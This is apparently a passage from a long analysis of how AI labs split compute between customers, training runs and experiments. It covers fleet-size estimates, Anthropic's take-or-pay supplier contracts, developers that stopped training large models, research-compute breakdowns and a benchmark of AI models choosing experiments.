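The labs' customers differ too. Sacra reports that in the first nine months of 2026, 21 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came from subscriptions and 79 per cent from customers who pay for what they use. Anthropic usually earns more when these customers run longer tasks. OpenAI had more than a billion weekly ChatGPT users by August 2026. When free users send more messages, OpenAI's costs rise without bringing in immediate revenue, and flat-fee subscribers have a similar effect until they reach a limit. OpenAI could restrict this use but would risk losing people who might later pay or see advertisements.

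The fall in OpenAI's research share from 74 per cent towards 60 is therefore what one would expect from a lab with a fast-growing user base, and doesn't imply that OpenAI had decided research was less valuable. Its spending on research and development still grew 2.5 times in 2025, and it could fund both research and serving because investors covered the losses. If they had stopped, an obvious way to save compute would have been to cut back on serving free users before reducing paid serving or research.

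The labs do not seem to devote a fixed share of compute to research. OpenAI's research share fell by at least ten percentage points in a year and Anthropic's rose by about fifteen, and no change in either lab's access to capital explains these shifts. The shifts could still be consistent with Epoch AI's argument for balance between training and inference, because research compute also includes experiments and internal use.

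### How large the fleets are

The share of compute that a lab gives to each use is hard to interpret without knowing how much compute the lab has. Epoch AI estimates how many H100-equivalents five labs used at the end of 2025, and gives a range that it thinks has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true figure.

| Lab | Median estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
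| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's chip count from the 1.9 gigawatts of power that the company disclosed. It allows for rounding and for doubt about what the figure includes, then divides the power among types of Nvidia chip in proportion to Nvidia's sales about a quarter earlier, to allow time for installation. Dividing each type's share by the power one chip uses gives the number of chips. A second calculation, from OpenAI's cloud spending, gives 1.64 million chips, which is close to the power-based estimate. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when power gives about 384,000 chips and spending about 506,000.

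For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies on OpenAI's investor memo, which put its rival at about 1.4 gigawatts. Slightly over half of that power probably ran Trainium2, an Amazon chip that delivers fewer H100-equivalents per megawatt than Anthropic's other chips do. The median calculation is roughly

1,380 megawatts × (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977) ≈ 1.19 million

A rival's estimate is not an ideal starting point, but this one has some independent support. Epoch AI estimates that two Amazon campuses alone gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic also rents many chips from Google and others.

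Applying each lab's 2025 research share of compute spending to these fleets gives Anthropic about 0.7 million H100-equivalents for research and OpenAI between 0.9 and 1.1 million. This suggests that Anthropic entered 2026 with about two-thirds to four-fifths of OpenAI's research capacity, even though it spent less than half as much on research compute in 2025 as OpenAI paid Microsoft for it. The estimates apply a full year's spending share to chips counted on the last day of the year, so they may be too high or too low for either lab.

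Anthropic's compute spending has continued to catch up with OpenAI's. It is growing fourfold a year, compared with about threefold for OpenAI, according to Josh You of Epoch AI (2026) in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026.

### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

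No comparable split exists for Google or Meta. Together they own about a third of the world's AI compute, but they also use it for advertising, search, social media and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Epoch AI is not sure that their frontier labs use even half of it. In its estimates of the labs' compute, Epoch tries to exclude systems such as those that choose advertisements, as well as Google chips that other companies rent. The line between lab work and other work is unclear, because some of Google DeepMind's research may improve Google's ordinary products.

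Google must use a lot of compute to serve its models, since its Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026. Nobody outside the company can say how that compares with the compute it uses for research. Meta has disclosed even less about how it divides its compute.

Epoch AI is more confident about the size of SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's lab formerly called xAI, because it knows a lot about the Colossus data centres. But Epoch AI has published no figure for how the lab divides its chips. Unusually, the lab's parent, SpaceX, also rents capacity to rival labs, including Anthropic and Google. SpaceX's share-sale prospectus recorded a contract with Anthropic worth $1.25 billion a month, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors.

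SpaceX rented its chips to a competitor, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has done on this scale. This fits the view that paying customers come first, at least for a lab whose own models bring in less revenue than the rent would. SpaceX raised $86 billion by selling shares in June 2026, so a lack of investors didn't force it to rent the chips out. Some of them were also a poor fit for its largest training runs, so the deal may have slowed its research less than the size of the contract suggests.

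## How a shortage of money differs from a shortage of chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rationed compute in 2025 and 2026 because they could not get enough chips, while investors kept offering them money. A lab that lost access to capital would keep all its chips at first, because it rents most of them under contracts that last for years.

Many compute contracts are take-or-pay, so the lab owes a fixed minimum even if its funding falls. It can try to cover the gap by earning more from the same chips or by renting some of them to another company. If that doesn't raise enough, it defaults.

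### What a fixed bill does to research

Suppose a lab pays $100 million a year for each of its 100 units of compute, and uses 40 to serve customers and 60 for research. A funding round then leaves it $3 billion a year short of its planned spending, and it decides to cover the whole gap by taking compute from research. How much research compute it loses depends on what customers would pay for the extra capacity and on what its contracts allow. The table shows how many of the 60 research units remain if the lab chooses the available option that takes the fewest.

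| Extra revenue from each unit moved to customers | The lab must pay for every unit | It must pay, but can rent units out for $80 million each | It can cancel units |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| $75 million | 20 | 22.5 | 30 |
| $50 million | 0 | 22.5 | 30 |

In the first row, customers are still queueing and a unit earns more from them than it costs, so the lab would move chips to them whether or not it could cancel its contracts. Being able to cancel matters when demand is weak. A lab that can cancel saves $100 million for each unit it gives up and never has to lose more than 30 units. A lab that has to pay regardless saves nothing by giving up chips, and it may have to turn its whole research fleet over to customers who pay little for it.

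A rich lab that lost 30 of its 100 units in a compute shortage would not need to raise cash. With the logarithmic returns of the customers-first model, it would cut the compute for customers and for research by 30 per cent each, which would leave 42 units for research. In this example, a lab that has all 100 units but no money can end up doing less research than the rich lab does with 70.

### What Anthropic owes

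Anthropic's share-sale document gives the clearest public view of such contracts. Tom's Hardware used the 26 October 2026 version to list what Anthropic owes each supplier and whether it can leave the contract. The largest contracts are below. Nscale and Lambda rent out Nvidia chips.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only on a default |
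| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it has not delivered |
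| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | In limited cases; Anthropic pays only for capacity it has accepted |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a building in time |

CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on an earlier confidential draft, quotes the central clause of the Google deal: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Amazon's terms are similar. In that draft, Anthropic put its total commitments at $518 billion or more, about 80 per cent of which either could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use. The amounts for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom add up to almost exactly that 80 per cent.

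These minimums cover seven to ten years. If they apply only to the total, Anthropic could ease a brief shortage of money by buying less from Google in a bad year and catching up later. It could not do this if there are also yearly minimums.

The SpaceX contract works differently, and it is a large part of the near-term bill. Once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, the fee will be about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter. That is nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five biggest deals cost $103 billion a year, and cancelling this one would cut that by more than a third.

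But Anthropic could not cancel quickly. Neither side can leave the contracts until their initial periods end in January and March 2027. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates that, with 90 days' notice, the contracts could end in late April and late June at the earliest. If investors had stopped funding Anthropic in November 2026, it would have had to keep paying SpaceX for at least five more months.

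SpaceX can leave on the same terms. *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* (Malik, 2026) reports that Musk said in June the deal was short "because we might need the compute back". In November an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts suggested that the contract would end by the middle of 2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite, according to Infobae. The exit clause is a danger to Anthropic while chips are scarce, because it could lose capacity it needs, but if money were scarce instead, the clause would be a relief because Anthropic could stop paying for that capacity.

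None of this is urgent for Anthropic. It owes $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, according to CNN Chile, and had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of that month. In November Anthropic (2026) announced that it would sell about 956 million new shares at $83 each, or $79 billion before fees. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) cites reports that investors had asked for nearly seven times the number of shares on offer.

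The cushion would matter if sales stalled. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October. If revenue stayed at that level for a year, the $69.8 billion would take 86 cents of each dollar, before salaries and partner fees, compared with the 58 cents that compute took in the third quarter.

### Customers and suppliers who share the risk

*Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes a mismatch between Anthropic and its customers, many of whom have no such obligations. Anthropic has been trying to reduce it by offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year take-or-pay contracts of their own, with a minimum spend. Customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future revenue by the end of September, up from $10.8 billion in June, according to Sacra. Those contracts would help in a shortage of money, but Anthropic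 would also have to keep enough chips available to honour them, which would limit how far it could protect research.

Suppliers have also taken on some of the risk. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which summarises a report in Fortune, describes a March 2026 deal that lets Anthropic pay up to $42 billion of its lease bills by giving Broadcom convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can turn into shares. The notes normally carry 9 per cent interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, the rate rises to 13 per cent and Broadcom may convert the notes at 85 per cent of the shares' market price.

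This would let Anthropic keep its chips through a difficult period, but at a 15 per cent discount, each dollar borrowed could cost existing shareholders about $1.18 in shares, a cash premium of roughly 0.18. In the customers-first model, that premium would lower a research share of 50 per cent to about 46 per cent. The revenue targets could have a larger effect, because they give Anthropic a reason to favour serving customers even before it misses a target.

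If Anthropic stopped paying altogether, lenders would take back equipment and try to sell it. In a separate $63 billion deal, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. Broadcom has agreed to make up the difference if the equipment sells for less than 72.5 per cent of what is still owed. If Anthropic owed $10 billion and the equipment sold for $5 billion, Broadcom would pay $2.25 billion and the lenders would lose $2.75 billion. Because they could lose so much, Broadcom and the lenders would probably rather give Anthropic more time to pay. A young lab with small suppliers might not be given extra time.

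### Chips at short notice

Anthropic could fairly quickly drop the extra compute it buys at short notice. This compute cost $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to reports by The Tribune and CNN Chile on the amended filing of 2 November. Anthropic said it cost significantly more than capacity bought under multi-year agreements and was the main reason an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third. Non-cash charges of $2 billion for its donation programme also contributed.

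The $5 billion was about half of Anthropic's compute spending in the quarter. The remaining $4.9 billion was less than the $5.6 billion it spent in total in the second quarter. Spending under long contracts rarely falls, so Anthropic was probably buying short-term compute in the spring too. Some of it may have come from SpaceX. SpaceX's original fee of $1.25 billion a month would be $3.75 billion a quarter, though it is unclear whether Anthropic counts that capacity as short-term.

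A lab short of money would presumably let its short-term compute purchases lapse first. If short-term compute costs 50 per cent more per chip-hour than the rest, dropping all of it would halve Anthropic's compute bill but also remove about 41 per cent of its chip-hours. It would then have to decide which uses of compute to cut. Anthropic bought the extra chips because customers wanted more than it could supply, but it runs its capacity as one pool, so it could cut research instead.

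Anthropic told investors that it expects its use of short-term compute to keep growing in the near term. A shortage of chips is gradually costing the company money, but it can easily afford this.

### Renting chips to a rival

A lab can rent chips to other companies as well as using them for training, experiments and its own customers. SpaceX was training Grok 5, its next model, at its Colossus II site while selling Anthropic access to capacity at both Colossus sites, according to its share-sale document. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the passage.

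Google became SpaceX's second big computing tenant in June 2026, when it agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for 110,000 Nvidia chips, about $30 billion in all. A Google spokesperson called the deal "bridge capacity" to meet unexpectedly high demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for businesses, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). Either side can leave on 90 days' notice after the end of 2026, according to NewsGhana's *Google Rents AI Compute From SpaceX for US$920 Million*.

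The fee is about $11.50 per chip-hour, nearly three times the $4.08 that one of Nvidia's most advanced chips rented for in the spring. The comparison is rough because the fee also covers other processors and memory, and the chips may be newer, but it suggests that a buyer in a hurry pays a great deal for a large block of chips.

At full delivery, Anthropic and Google together would pay SpaceX about $12 billion a quarter. NewsGhana reports that SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $2.5 billion. SpaceX could hardly have earned $12 billion a quarter by running Grok on the same chips.

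If a lab can rent out its chips, any other use has to be worth at least the rent. If another company will pay $80 million a year for a unit, the lab loses by keeping it on an experiment worth $60 million. A compute shortage raises the rent and therefore that minimum. SpaceX's contracts have short notice periods, so it can take its chips back if using them for Grok becomes worth more than the rent.

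OpenAI and Anthropic would find this harder because they own little hardware. They would have to sublet chips that belong to their suppliers, who may not allow it. Some of those suppliers also run cloud businesses and would compete for the same customers. Anthropic's largest commitments are for Google-designed chips called TPUs. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA, cited by UA.News, thought these carried more re-leasing risk than Nvidia's because fewer companies are set up to use them.

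### Whether money or chips is the limit

Anthropic told investors that future demand would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". This is true for Anthropic at the prices in its long-term contracts, but less true for the whole market. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so a rich lab could bid for some of the rest. Anthropic did this with SpaceX, and Google followed within weeks.

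The chip shortage in 2026 was therefore partly a shortage of chips at low prices, and a lab with more money could have partly eased it by paying more. Research then competed with customers for compute at the high short-term price instead of the low contract price, which made weak experiments harder to justify.

This may change as the labs take up more of the world's compute. In a rough illustration by Epoch AI, the two labs start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, and their fleets grow fourfold a year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent in five. At the same rates, their 15 to 20 per cent share would reach 20 to 27 per cent by the end of 2026. Once little compute is left to bid for, extra money would mostly raise prices, and a lab could grow only as fast as factories and power stations allowed.

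Epoch AI doubts that the whole industry could speed up enough to match the labs' growth. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1 per cent of world output. To keep the labs growing fourfold once they had used up the slack, that spending would have to more than double each year. If it couldn't, any lab that could still raise money would be limited by chips. If money ran out first, some factories and data centres would never be built, and the labs would be short of both money and chips.

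### Three developers that gave up large models

Between 2024 and 2025, three smaller developers had to make a choice that the labs discussed so far have never faced, and each stopped training large models of its own.

Inflection, founded in 2022 by Mustafa Suleyman and others, made a chatbot called Pi. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and other investors and said it was building a cluster of 22,000 H100 chips. Nine months later, less than two weeks after Inflection released a new model, Suleyman and most of the staff left for Microsoft. Inflection still had cash, but it had very little revenue to help persuade investors to pay for the next, larger model. Microsoft reportedly paid it about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its technology. Inflection kept Pi running and turned to adapting models for businesses. Its new chief executive, Sean White, told TechCrunch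 in November 2024 that it was no longer competing to build the next generation of models.

Former Google researchers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021 to let users talk to invented characters, and the company at first trained its models from scratch. In August 2024 both founders returned to Google with part of the research team, and Google licensed the company's technology in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Character.AI kept its product and its roughly 20 million monthly users, and said it would rely more on models made by others and focus on adapting them. That October, its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become too expensive for even a well-funded start-up.

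Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's business in China, founded the Chinese company 01.AI in 2023. Its first models, called Yi, did well on public tests, and investors soon valued the company at more than $1 billion. In January 2025 Lee told the Chinese outlet LatePost that 01.AI would stop pursuing very large models, which he thought only the biggest technology companies could afford. 01.AI set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba's cloud business, and many of its pre-training staff reportedly moved to Alibaba. By March it had stopped pre-training and was selling businesses software built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that gives its models away.

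### How far these cases carry over

All three developers gave up their most expensive research and kept trying to sell something, as the customers-first view predicts. None of them published how it divided its compute, so the cases show which kind of work ended but not much about what share of compute went to research.

A leading lab would probably behave differently. None of the three earned much from customers, so they could not have paid for research by serving more of them, whereas Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly twice its whole compute bill. The three could also build products cheaply on models that other developers had trained, but Anthropic's pricing power depends on having better models than the free ones. A start-up that stops training can often avoid renting the next cluster. Anthropic has already committed to chips it won't receive until 2027 or later,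 and would still owe for them if it stopped.

Large labs could still run short of money despite tens of billions in revenue, because their costs have grown too. OpenAI is closer to the three start-ups' position than Anthropic is, since its operating loss in early 2026 was larger than its revenue. The start-ups gave up before their cash ran out, after comparing the cost of the next model with the money they could expect to raise and deciding that they could not keep up. A large lab would have to make the same comparison if each generation of models kept costing several times more than the last and its investors were no longer willing to fund it.

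Some of what happened had little to do with compute. Inflection lost most of its staff at once and could not easily have trained another large model even with the money. 01.AI gave up pre-training soon after DeepSeek released free models, which would have made 01.AI's own models less valuable in any case. Other developers with tight budgets, such as MiniMax and Z.ai, kept training their own models, so giving up was not inevitable.

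Google and Microsoft could also absorb the start-ups' research teams and repay their investors for a few billion dollars or less each. Few buyers could afford Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026. If it ran short of money, its suppliers and lenders would probably have to keep it going while it cut back. They would want it to protect the revenue that pays them, and they would have reason to let it finish its next model, because without one that revenue might not last.

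## Whether final training runs or exploratory experiments are cut first

A lab that must cut research compute can delay or shrink its next final training run, or run fewer experiments. At the three companies with usable figures, final runs used about a tenth to a quarter of research compute. A deep cut would therefore have to fall mostly on experiments and other work that never reaches customers directly.

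### How research compute divides

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and published what they had spent on research compute. Denain and Wu estimated how much of that money went to final training runs and compared the results with OpenAI's.

| | Research compute | Final runs, estimated | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | About $480 million | 9.6% |
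| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | About $27 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | About $32 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu started with the number of operations used to train each released model. They converted this into dollars by assuming a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and a range of utilisation rates. They counted models released up to three months after the spending period, because a company pays for a model well before it comes out. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values. Each repetition used the same price for every model, so a wrong guess about prices would not average out.

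Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips used for GPT-4.5, the largest run in OpenAI's total, than about the number of operations. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at the same range of prices. Middle values give about $390 million, most of OpenAI's spending on final runs. If all three values were at the top of their ranges, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, or 24 per cent of OpenAI's research compute.

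The share of research compute that went to final training runs is least certain for MiniMax. The company also makes video models called Hailuo, and Denain and Wu could only say that training Hailuo 02 cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 6.4 to 23.5. That is probably too low, because the total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. If Hailuo 02 cost $51 million, final runs took almost half of MiniMax's research compute.

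The other two shares could be too high. Z.ai's total covers only computing it bought from other companies, so it leaves out any experiments on its own machines. OpenAI's total assumes that the company spread part of its research bill over two years. If OpenAI spread that part over four years, research compute was $7 billion and final runs took about 7 per cent of it.

All three shares would probably be larger if measured in operations instead of dollars. Tom's Hardware reports a single combined figure for Anthropic's training, research and internal use, so the best evidence about how labs divide research compute comes from one year at OpenAI and two much smaller companies.

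### What MiniMax and Z.ai spend on customers

MiniMax earned $79.0 million in revenue and $20.1 million in gross profit in 2025 (MiniMax, 2026), so its cost of sales was about $59 million. If all of that was spent on compute for customers, and the research figures from a slightly earlier period are comparable, about 29 per cent of MiniMax's compute spending went to serving customers, 16 per cent to final training runs and 55 per cent to other research. Final runs and other research together took around 70 per cent, a share similar to Anthropic's in early 2026, although MiniMax had less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue.

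MiniMax's serving costs are growing faster than its research costs. The growth rates it published imply that its cost of sales rose 2.2-fold in 2025. Research and development spending, which includes salaries, rose by about a third, from $189 million to $253 million, according to Jiemian's *MiniMax revenue jumps 159% in first results since IPO*.

Z.ai, listed as Knowledge Atlas, told shareholders that it had achieved "extreme cost optimization" in running its models and that they ran about as efficiently on Chinese chips as on the best foreign ones. Its revenue in the first half of 2025 was $27.3 million, according to Caixin Global (2025). Unless it was selling at a very large loss, serving customers cost far less than the $216 million it spent on research compute over a year.

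Investors were willing to fund both companies' losses in this period, so neither had to choose between research and survival. Z.ai planned to spend about 70 per cent of the money from its Hong Kong listing on developing models. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the company had an adjusted loss of 3.18 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million yuan, and then planned to raise another 15 billion yuan in Shanghai. Both companies also raised the prices developers pay for their models, because demand was strong and compute was short.

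### What a cut would have to take

A lab that must cut its research compute by a third or by half could cancel every final training run or protect them all. The table shows how much of its other research it would lose in each case.

| Research divided as at | Cut by a third, no final runs | Cut by a third, final runs protected | Cut by half, no final runs | Cut by half, final runs protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
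| OpenAI | 26% | 37% | 45% | 55% |
| Z.ai | 24% | 38% | 43% | 57% |
| MiniMax | 14% | 43% | 35% | 65% |

Even if a lab with OpenAI's 2024 split cancelled all its final training runs, it would still have to drop a quarter of its other research to cut its research compute by a third. To save only 5 per cent, it could halve the size of its final runs.

Annual averages also understate how many chips a large run occupies while it lasts. OpenAI's final runs together took about 7 per cent of its compute spending in 2024. But the 40,000 to 100,000 chips that probably trained GPT-4.5 would have been 8 to 26 per cent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of that year, and a larger share during the run, when the fleet was smaller. Delaying a run like that would free a lot of compute for a few months, which might be enough if the lab expected new funding soon.

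### The case for cutting experiments

Experiments are easier to cut than final training runs because customers and investors notice when a lab misses an announced model release but don't see the experiments it cancels. The effect of cancelling a hundred small experiments may not show for a year, and even then nobody can be sure which model would have been better if they had run.

A lab can also cut experiments one at a time. Managers can refuse a project before it starts, as OpenAI's did when they denied compute credits to some researchers. They can stop a running experiment without wasting much, whereas stopping a final run halfway wastes most of what the lab has spent on it.

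A sensible lab would cut its least promising experiments first, so the early cuts should do relatively little harm. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a lab that loses a quarter of its experimental compute does research about 13 per cent more slowly.

This is less true of the experiments that prepare a final run. They show whether a new method still works at a larger scale, and a lab that skips them risks discovering that it doesn't after committing tens of thousands of chips. If cutting $20 million of tests raises the chance of wasting a $400 million run by 5 percentage points, the lab has saved nothing on average. A lab short of money would therefore do better to cut research that might produce results in several years than the tests for its next model, although the long-term work may matter more.

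### The case for shrinking or delaying final runs

A final run is one large expense that a lab can postpone. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. Although money was not the reason, the delay shows that even a leading lab can postpone a large run while its business keeps growing.

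A lab can also release a better model after a smaller run, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than the run for GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. Every previous GPT model had used more compute than its predecessor, typically about 100 times as much per full generation.

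The saving came from better post-training, the stage after pre-training that includes reinforcement learning. Labs had typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From about September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made additional post-training much more useful. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a lab reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, they cut a model's pre-training cost from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training stays at $2 million.

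OpenAI might have built an even better model by applying those methods to one as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that this would have taken more time, experiments and training data than OpenAI had. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and saw this as "a big disaster".

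OpenAI spent much more on research compute in 2025 than in 2024, even though the final run of its flagship model used less compute. Epoch AI puts the research spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and, from projections reported in the press, about $9 billion in 2025. This suggests that most of the increase went to experiments. It is the best public example of a lab protecting experiments ahead of the size of a final run. But OpenAI had plenty of money and was mainly short of time, so the example shows that a lab can make this choice but is weaker evidence of what it would do if it had to save cash.

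The example also shows why cutting experiments first might be unwise. OpenAI could train a cheaper model because earlier research had produced a better method. A lab that stopped such research might save money this year but need a larger run next year to keep up.

This saving is hard to repeat, because scaling up post-training adds little compute only while post-training is a small share of the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that labs were increasing this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, and in September 2025 it thought they could not keep up that pace for much more than a year. It therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

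The evidence on later models is consistent with that forecast but does not confirm it. In March 2026, Sam Altman said OpenAI was training what he thought would be the world's best model at its first site in Abilene, Texas. *GPT 6*, a commentator's collection of dated remarks, takes this model to be GPT-6. In April, speaking about the Sora video app, which OpenAI was giving up, Altman said the company needed to concentrate its compute on the next generation of models. When GPT-6 Astra was released that September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credited it to years of research and "large investments" in both pre-training and reinforcement learning. That phrase does not give the size of the training run, so nobody outside OpenAI can say for certain whether it was larger than GPT-4.5's, or by how much.

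When OpenAI was short of chips that spring, it closed a product and continued a large training run. So its cuts over two years do not follow a simple order. It let the final run shrink when it had found a way to improve its models with less compute, and it appears to have protected a large run when it thought greater scale would be worthwhile again.

### Whether people can replace experiments

A lab that loses experiments might make up for some of them by designing the rest more carefully, running smaller ones and rejecting weak ideas without testing them. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, which measures how readily a lab can replace one with the other. If the elasticity is above 1, they are substitutes, and more of one can largely make up for less of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits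 what the lab can do with the other. At 0, the lab needs them in fixed proportions.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. (Wu is also a co-author of the research breakdown above.) They reasoned that when compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, a lab that can easily substitute will buy much more compute per researcher. Their first equation is

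ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

Here *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage, *r* is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which implies that compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

Their second equation assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. As those models grow, each useful experiment becomes larger, so Whitfill and Wu added the compute used to train the lab's models, *T*:

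ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) · ln(T) + constant

With this change, the estimate fell to −0.10. An elasticity of substitution cannot be negative, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which implies that experiments and researchers are close to perfect complements.

The two estimates disagree because their equations lead to different interpretations of the same history. Over the decade, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and labs bought far more of it per employee. In the first equation, this looks like labs replacing expensive people with cheap compute. But the labs' models grew faster than computing got cheaper, so an experiment near full size became more expensive relative to a researcher. Labs kept paying for such experiments anyway, so in the second equation it looks like they could not do without them.

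The difference would matter a great deal to a lab short of compute. Suppose compute and researchers start equally important and the lab loses half its experimental compute. With an elasticity of 2.58, its research effort falls to about 73 per cent of its previous level, and the lab would need 62 per cent more researchers to restore it. Research effort falls to 50 per cent if the elasticity is 0, and no number of extra researchers would help.

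Neither estimate is solid. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the first dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, just low enough to indicate complements. It was 1.49 when they used only data since 2020. The second stayed near or below 0 in all these tests, but it depends on a doubtful assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of full-size experiments a lab could run, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

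By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's other research used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs in 2024, far from a third. Using the wrong ratio would affect the two estimates only if the true ratio changed, because the constant in the equation would absorb a fixed error. OpenAI's ratio seems to have changed a lot between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Even if human researchers can make up for fewer experiments, a lab short of money may not be able to hire them. It would be more likely to use AI systems as researchers, and these also run on the lab's chips.

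### Whether AI researchers can replace experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. In each of eight tasks, such as selecting data for pre-training, the model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A second model, the same one throughout, wrote the code and ran the experiments on one H100 chip for at most 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to do the same job and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

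Each model's score was its compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain result and the model needed 20, the multiplier was 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent range of 1.15 to 4.37.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether a model that thinks more needs fewer experiments. They ran Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort, then in a fourth version that had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The multiplier rose with the amount of thinking. The fourth version often predicted a result in advance, listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment early, and searched the literature more widely. It used chip time 1.38 times as efficiently as the standard version at maximum effort, but cost 53 per cent more overall. The 1.38 estimate comes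 from six tasks and has a 95 per cent range of 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have made no difference.

The extra thinking cost about $140 per run at the prices customers pay. By a rough calculation, it saved about $28 of chip time, because a full run used $100 of chip time and a multiplier of 1.38 cuts that by about 28 per cent. At those prices, the lab would do better to run the experiments than to pay for the extra thinking. But Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs, so the thinking might cost it only about $21, slightly less than it saved. For experiments on thousands of chips, the saving would be much larger relative to the cost if the same amount of thinking cut chip time by the same fraction. *TasteVal* ran every experiment on one chip, so it cannot show whether this would happen.

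The multiplier also measures time saved on the same hardware. A model with a multiplier of 2 reaches a result in half the time, but a lab that has lost half its chips can't assume the model would reach that result in the original time on the chips that remain.

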